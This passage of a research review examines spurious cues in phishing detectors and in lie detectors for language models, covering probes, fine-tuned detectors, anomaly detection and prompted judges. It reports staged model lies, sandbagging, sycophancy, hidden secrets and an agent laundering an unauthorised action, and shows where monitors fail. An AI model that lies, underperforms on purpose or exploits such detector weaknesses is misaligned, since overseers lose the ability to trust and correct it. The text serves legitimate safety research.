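F is the set of all tokens in the email, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v is the predicted probability of spam when the model is given only the tokens in a set. In an invented example with two tokens, the probability is 10% with neither, 60% with "FREE", 5% with "Security" and 20% with both. "FREE" adds 50 percentage points on its own and 15 when "Security" is already there, so its value is the average, +32.5 points. "Security" subtracts 5 points on its own and 40 when "FREE" is already there, so its value is −22.5 points. The two values add up to +10 points, the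 rise from 10% to 20%.

The fine-tuned Gemma model classified a commercial newsletter about computer security as legitimate, although the dataset labelled it as spam, because "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". It also recognised an advance-fee fraud that the dataset had mislabelled as legitimate, partly from the words "transaction" and "confidence". Bobe and colleagues infer that the model had learned to equate a formal, professional style with legitimate mail, and that this rule could override its knowledge of spam.

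That explanation is plausible for a model trained largely on Enron mail, but a few hand-picked examples are weak evidence for it. The word "security" could have lowered the score because of its meaning rather than its professional tone. Rewriting the same emails in a casual style would be a better test. The newsletter is also a doubtful example of a missed attack, since an unwanted newsletter isn't phishing.

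Mislabelled emails may also have affected the results. The researchers used the same Gemma model to check the labels, and its high-confidence classifications contradicted 17% of those in the Enron data, 22% in the newer dataset and 1% of those it checked in SpamAssassin. They acknowledge that these are only potential errors, because no person checked them all. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the model's 91% accuracy on the mixed test, where its classifications differed from only 9% of the labels at any level of confidence.

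### Matched emails

Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, generated new emails instead of combining archives. They invented an energy company called Nebulon and had ChatGPT 5.2 write pairs of emails, one legitimate and one phishing, in a similar tone and about the same situation, such as a payroll adjustment or a shared document. People reviewed each pair, revised many of the emails and removed 23 of the 169 candidates, leaving 77 legitimate and 69 phishing emails across 17 workplace themes.

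Matching makes topic a much weaker cue, since both classes contain bills, travel plans and password notices. The researchers also gave some legitimate emails suspicious features. The last column below is the share of phishing emails with a feature divided by the share of legitimate emails with it.

| Feature | Legitimate | Phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent language | 10.4% | 62.3% | 6.0 |
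| Request for personal information | 6.5% | 31.9% | 4.9 |
| External sender | 18.2% | 73.9% | 4.1 |
| Generic greeting | 45.5% | 60.9% | 1.3 |
| Link | 51.9% | 66.7% | 1.3 |
| Attachment | 24.7% | 27.5% | 1.1 |

Links and attachments are almost useless as evidence of phishing here, but an external sender is still strong evidence. A rule that flagged every external email would have a recall of 73.9% and a false positive rate of 18.2%. The same rule would be unusable in a department that deals mainly with customers or suppliers, because most of its normal mail comes from outside the company.

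Thirty people completed a short training course on phishing and then judged the emails one at a time. They caught 74.7% of the phishing and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate emails. Each additional feature from the table made phishing easier to recognise but also lowered the odds of judging a legitimate email correctly by about 32%. Some of the features that can mislead a detector therefore misled people too.

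Logistic regression on the words of the emails, including the sender's address, classified 75.3% of emails correctly in ten-fold cross-validation. A random forest on the same words classified 95.9% correctly, with an AUROC of 0.994. Winokur and colleagues take this as evidence that the dataset contains a learnable signal.

The random forest beat trained people by almost 14 points, which is surprising for a detector with only about 130 training emails. One possible reason is that the same language model wrote all the emails under similar instructions. In later rounds, the researchers added details such as unencrypted "http" links, misleading file extensions and imitation domains to make the phishing more realistic. A random forest could do very well on this dataset by learning a few such details, but another attacker might not use them. Winokur and colleagues note that generated text may contain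 artefacts, and that their results do not show how a detector would perform on real company mail. Holding out whole themes would be a harder test than cross-validation, but the same model would still have written both the training and test emails.

Matching has also helped with fraud in other media. *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic phone calls, compares fraudulent calls with lawful ones on closely related topics, and reports that this made shortcuts less effective at separating the two. Monthly editions add new scams and the old editions stay unchanged, so researchers can test a detector on both.

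### Checking the claimed sender

Even with better training data, a detector still has to learn what phishing looks like. Phishing emails often claim to come from an organisation that didn't send them, so *PiMRef* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead checks that claim against a list of the organisation's real email domains.

PiMRef first finds the words that identify the supposed sender, such as "Google Research" in a signature. It looks up that identity in its knowledge base and compares the listed domains with the sender's address. It then checks whether the email tells the recipient to do something, such as follow a link or reply. PiMRef flags the email only if the address contradicts the claimed identity and the email contains such an instruction.

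Standard email authentication only checks whether a server has permission to send mail for a domain, so a criminal who registers a new domain can pass the check and still sign the email as somebody else.

This approach also differs from learning which senders are trustworthy. A detector that has learned to associate "PayPal" with phishing may flag PayPal's real emails, while PiMRef would accept them if they came from a listed domain. The check also works the same way when the criminals in the invoice example switch to fake password notices, because the notice is suspicious for claiming to come from the IT department but arriving from an outside address.

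Liu and colleagues tested the phishing detector PiMRef on 10,183 real emails that five university accounts had received over three years. Its precision was 92.1% and its recall was 87.9%, and it took a median of 0.05 seconds per email. They report that, on older phishing benchmarks, it improved precision over existing detectors by 8.8% without reducing recall.

PiMRef's precision depends on how common phishing is. The field results imply about 7.5 false alarms for every 100 phishing emails. If phishing were a tenth as common and PiMRef flagged the same share of normal mail, that number would rise to about 75, and precision would fall to about 54%.

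Liu and colleagues report a much larger advantage on SpearMail, a set of 14,672 phishing emails that they generated for 681 researchers from public profiles. A language model inferred each person's interests, chose relevant organisations and wrote invitations in the organisations' names. PiMRef raised recall by 95.2% over existing detectors. But the test was very favourable to PiMRef, because every email impersonated a real organisation, came from a random address and invited the recipient to do something, which are the conditions PiMRef looks for. The result shows that fluent, personalised writing doesn't defeat the check, but it is little evidence of how PiMRef handles phishing that makes no false claim of identity.

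The method also depends on its knowledge base, which may not include small suppliers. A real company that sends mail through a contractor's domain could also trigger a false alarm. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a similar gap in SmishX, a detector for text-message phishing. SmishX caught messages with fraudulent contact details for well-known brands but missed some for lesser-known ones. A new system with its own verifier, using the same language model, raised recall from 91.3% to 100% on 287 phishing messages. Recall was also 100% on the 259 messages whose labels the researchers had not changed during their review.

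PiMRef still needs trained language models to find the claimed identity and the instruction, which could make mistakes on unfamiliar formats. It would miss some attacks even with perfect extraction. Liu and colleagues exclude emails from hacked accounts at the impersonated organisation, because those come from the correct domain, and openings such as "Hi, are you available?", which claim no identity. In NEST-Phish, 18 of the 69 phishing emails did not appear to come from an external sender, and some of these relied on an inappropriate request. To catch an email from a colleague's hacked account, a detector has to judge whether that colleague would have any reason to ask for a password.

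## Lie detectors and general-purpose language models, 2025 to 2026

Phishing researchers can collect emails that criminals sent, but developers who want to detect lies told by language models have very few natural examples. They have to stage the lies, which leaves spurious cues in the training data.

A lie detector would be useful because a model that conceals a wrong goal is harder to correct than one that pursues it openly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes two hopes for such detectors. The first is that a detector could be part of a larger auditing toolkit, where it would help even if it responded to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The second is that it could support, with 95% confidence, a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". A detector that relies partly on spurious cues might serve the first purpose but not the second.

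A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so researchers ask it a question in a neutral setting and treat the answer as its belief. They then give it a reason to answer differently, such as an instruction, a threat or a role to play. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply in Liars' Bench, a public dataset of model lies, counts as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. A detector trained on such data could learn to recognise the instruction, or the model's obedience to it, instead of the lie.

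### Training on half the types of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector trained on some types of lie can catch others. The AI company Anthropic published their paper, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They staged lies in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. The table describes four types of lie and a cue that a detector could learn for each.

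| Type of lie | How the researchers staged it | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|
| Factual lie | The model plays a role, such as a family's publicist, that gives it a reason to deny a known fact | The style of a public denial |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | A prompt threatens a chess program with shutdown if it plays too well | The threat |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Examples teach the model that starred answers are correct; it picks a wrong starred answer and justifies it without mentioning the star | The star |
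| Sycophancy | The user states a wrong opinion and the model abandons its earlier answer | Agreement with the user |

An answer that contradicted the model's neutral answer became a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about how the researchers had produced them, and removed borderline cases. This review changed about 25% of the labels.

The researchers fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer the question "Did you lie?". They trained on half of the types of lie and tested on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and honest replies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 training examples, and with further training, AUROC on new types still remained below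 AUROC on the trained types.

Detectors trained on a combination of lie types also generalised no better than those trained on one type. They transferred between lies that were superficially similar. A detector trained on one kind of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others, and one trained on false denials of an ability to handle ASCII (plain keyboard characters) also caught deliberate underperformance at chess, which likewise involves a claimed inability. But training on factual lies did not help with role play, and detectors trained on other types almost never caught sandbagging.

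The result fits the finding that lying is among the weakest features when it competes with tone or format. But Hopkins and colleagues did not remove particular cues from the transcripts, so the pattern of transfer is only indirect evidence that the detectors relied on them. Claiming to be unable to do something is also arguably part of sandbagging, much as a bill is part of invoice fraud.

### Whether the examples were lies

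Wrong labels could also explain poor transfer. If a share e of balanced labels is wrong at random, even a perfect lie detector can score no more than:

AUROC = 1 − e

The detectors scored 0.95 on familiar types, so random label errors there can't have exceeded about 5% on average. Random errors in a quarter of the labels would have limited scores to 0.75, about what the detectors scored on new types. Systematic errors are a more plausible problem, because a detector can learn them. Review changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message more favourably if it appears to be its own. If the remaining labels count ordinary changes of answer as lies, a detector will learn to flag agreement. The evidence on label quality is thin, since one person checked ten or fewer examples of each type and agreed with GPT-5 on between 60% and 100% of them.

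A second explanation is that models may have no access to the reasons for their own answers. In the unfaithful-reasoning setting, the star may determine the answer while the model builds its justification from the question alone. The justification would then be false, but the model would not be hiding anything it could report. Asking whether "the AI" had lied worked better than asking "did you lie?". This fits the second explanation, but it could also mean that models playing a role avoid breaking character.

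Some cases labeled as lies may not be lies. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it because of how the user phrased the question, without intending to mislead. A model playing a publicist may in some sense hold the publicist's beliefs during the conversation. If so, a detector trained on these labels learns to detect a change of role.

These explanations are compatible with detectors using spurious cues. If the 12 settings have little in common beyond the label "lie", a detector can fit them only by learning features specific to each one. Part of the failure would then come from the researchers' decision to group these settings under one label, not from the training method.

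### Apollo's probes and a test on smaller models

Early results with probes were much better. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes logistic regression probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The main training set paired the same factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest. Tests covered role play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging, with reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

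The main probe had already shown signs of responding to more than deception. It fired far less on ordinary responses about unrelated subjects than on honest responses in the deception tests, so Apollo Research warned that the probe might partly detect "deception-related" text. It also fired on some honest confessions of earlier deception. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, reports high false positive rates for Apollo's probes on honest texts that look deceptive, such as sarcasm and recitals. Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, recall on role play fell from 96% to 73.2%.

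In 2026 an independent researcher tried similar probes on five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, training each probe on one of Apollo's three test datasets. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests that paired a probe with a dataset it was not trained on, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

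The probes trained on role play had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive. Reversing their scores would have raised the AUROC to between about 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them. The role-play data consists of free dialogue, while the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe scored 0.99 or more within the sandbagging data, which suggests that the data contains an easy cue, though the researcher did not identify one.

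### How much model size explains

Apollo's own role-play probe had worked well on the other deception tests with a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size is an obvious possible explanation. The study by Cooney and colleagues allows a partial check. They trained an Apollo-type probe on each of 31 models and tested it on lies the models told under varied instructions, pressures and roles. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models.

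| Model | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 0.80 |

Lies from more capable models were generally easier to detect. The rank correlation between a general capability index and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the study's four detectors. But parameter count is a poor guide, since the newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than Llama-3.3-70B.

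Gemma-2-9B was also one of the five small models, and here it scored only seven points below Llama-3.3-70B. The measures and test data differ, so this gap doesn't show exactly how much of the fall from about 0.9 to 0.468 is due to size, but size alone is unlikely to explain it. Other differences probably matter more. Apollo's main probe was trained on general facts, whereas each small-model probe was trained on a single deception dataset. The small models also processed text that Llama-3.3-70B had written instead of generating their own lies.

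Detection can also fail when model size stays the same. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter models to have secrets, such as a belief that the user is female, which the models used when translating into French but denied when asked. The Apollo-type probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on ordinary staged lies to 0.52 on lies about these secrets, told by the same models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold accounts for some of the loss in accuracy. The probe also did poorly when the secret came from a prompt instead of fine-tuning, which suggests that the unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make it fail.

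### Cues in the probes' training data

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for particular cues. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, each answering factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an assistant. That definition is debatable for role play, but a user who reads the answer is misinformed either way.

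In the original responses, every lie followed a role prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers after the role prompt. In a separate test, the true answer broke an instruction. For example, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the two answers were a correct 13 in round brackets and a wrong 11 in square brackets. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B.

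| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same role prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues, answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat, true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
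| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Scores far below chance are strong evidence of a cue, as in McCoy and colleagues' challenge set, and the first five probes evidently treated obedience as a sign of truth. DolusChat shows that balancing one cue can leave another in place. Its nearly 130,000 replies come in pairs with identical prompts, and the role prompt did not affect the probe. But the true replies repeat information from the prompt and the false ones contradict it, so truth still coincides with compliance.

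von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts and added questions with an order to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No". They labelled both possible answers by truth, so obedience now pointed the wrong way. Its perfect score on the disobedience test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data for that purpose. The 0.976 on role play is better evidence, because the training data contained no such roles, and the AUROC never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models.

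Other cues remain. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses answers to "did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the disobedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role prompt. The researchers don't know why, and they tested only short, single-turn conversations.

The added examples were chosen to contradict a known cue and not simply to increase variety, so their success need not conflict with the finding that more varied lies did not help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports another apparent exception to that finding, in which a probe trained on every domain did well on all of them. A probe trained only on lies told in a setting that expects falsehoods scored about 0.28 on other kinds of truth. The first probe shows that the activations contain a direction common to these kinds of lie, but it does not show that training on some kinds would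 find a direction that works for the rest. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) ranked directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to find the ones that transfer, but neither the rankings based on training data nor those based on target data identified them.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends separate probes for particular kinds of deception. This may suit a developer who knows which kinds to expect, but it does not cover unseen kinds.

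### Detecting unusual internal activity

Mechanistic anomaly detection learns what a model's internal activity looks like when the model behaves normally and flags outputs that come from unusual activity, so it doesn't need labelled lies. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They then trained detectors on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions that mentioned either name.

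One of their scores was the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations for a new example, μ is the average for trusted examples, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. A shift from μ adds more to D² in directions where the trusted examples vary little. For example, a shift of 1 in an independent direction adds 100 to D² if the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 1.

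When every trusted prompt says "Alice", activations that represent the name barely vary, so any other name looks highly abnormal to the detector. Detectors that learned the 29 addresses in the DARPA traffic made the same kind of error. To avoid this, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and kept the test names out of the trusted data. Detection improved on only one dataset. On the others, it stayed the same or got worse, often much worse.

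The remaining performance depended heavily on the task. Averaged over detectors, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic, but 0.49 and 0.53 for the two models on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Some of the high scores are also doubtful. Mistral never properly learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors averaged 0.88 on that task, so they were probably reacting to something else in the prompts.

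*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method, based on how a model's outputs depend on its parameters. It makes many small random changes to the parameters and records how the error changes on a new output and on a set of trusted examples. If the errors rise and fall together, the new output probably relies on the same internal processes as the trusted examples. A low average correlation counts as an anomaly. The method consistently scored 0.98 or more on language models with backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger), even when the models had learned to disguise their activations. But those triggers were planted deliberately, and an ordinary lie may use much the same processes as an honest answer, so the method might miss it.

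### Asking a general model

A developer can also ask a general language model to judge the transcript without training it on anomalies, so the model can't pick up keywords from an anomaly training set. In experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, the large model Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when asked whether a reply was a lie. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the form of the question, and smaller models were close to chance.

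The high score partly measures agreement between two language models, because GPT-5 had set the labels using written definitions of lying and some of the prompts gave Qwen the same definitions. Some settings also contained explicit instructions to lie, which make detection trivial for a judge that can see them. A judge has little evidence when the transcript doesn't reveal the lie. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work on seven kinds of lie in which every detector, including probes, did worst in those cases.

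Prompted models look much weaker when the prompt doesn't specify the kind of anomaly. In *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025) mixed texts on two topics, with the abnormal topic making up 1% to 5% of each collection. In one version they named the normal and abnormal topics and asked the model to label each text. In another they gave the model a sample of 500 texts and asked only which ones did not belong. The table gives the range of AUROC across collections and includes DATE, the older detector from Bejan and colleagues' benchmark.

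| Texts | GPT-4o, topics named | GPT-4o, topics not named | o1-preview, topics not named | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.98 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.69–0.91 |
| Computer newsgroups | 0.92–0.95 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Biographies | 0.80 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.50–0.71 | 0.55–0.62 |

A model that scored about 0.49 had usually found none of the anomalies and wrongly flagged a few normal texts. It often cited style or an incidental detail, such as the mention of a particular currency, to explain its choices. Barrett and colleagues suggest that these models may lack the concept of an anomaly. The task is also ambiguous, because a text can stand out in many ways and the prompt did not say to look for differences in topic. Reading 500 texts at once is also harder than labelling them, so the missing description may not explain the whole drop.

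This largely reconciles the two findings. The lie-detection prompt names the anomaly and often defines it, much like the version of the topic task in which GPT-4o did well. A description can therefore replace labelled examples, but somebody has to know what to describe, so it doesn't help a company find a kind of fraud that nobody there has thought of.

### Results with newer models

Barrett and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may do better at finding unnamed anomalies. On named anomalies, the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In Wang and Song's test, four recent models did well on hate speech, which can usually be recognised from the sentence alone. *SIM* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-4.1-nano on spam text messages, compared with 0.98 for a specialised detector, but GPT-4.1-nano is a small, older model.

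In a harder test, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Luna, a reasoning model from the same year, to judge how far an assistant had tailored its answer to a preference that the assistant could discover. The model's AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.73, even though the prompt specified what to look for. Access to the assistant's written reasoning raised it by 0.02 to 0.03. The researchers established that an answer was tailored by comparing it with the assistant's answer to the same question without the preference. The judge received one transcript at a time, so even a very capable model might have lacked the necessary evidence.

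Labelled examples can still give a detector an advantage when the lies are of a familiar kind. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compares methods of forecasting whether an AI agent will lie, using 959 new episodes from three models, including 65 that contained lies. The researchers fixed all the detectors before collecting these episodes.

| Detector | AUROC | Lies caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
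| Probes on internal activations | 0.85 | 60% |
| Text classifier trained on labelled episodes | 0.82 | 55% |
| Prompted model reading the agent's actions | 0.70 | 29% |
| Prompted model reading its reasoning and actions | 0.68 | 11% |

There were so few lies that the difference between the probes and the text classifier could be chance, but the probes clearly outperformed the prompted model that read the agent's reasoning. Forecasting a lie is harder than recognising one in a finished transcript, so these scores are consistent with Qwen's 0.98. The trained detectors learned from labelled episodes of the same kind, but the forecasts still worked mainly on one kind of lie, in which the agent tried to launder an unauthorised action. AUROC on the remaining lies was 0.56.
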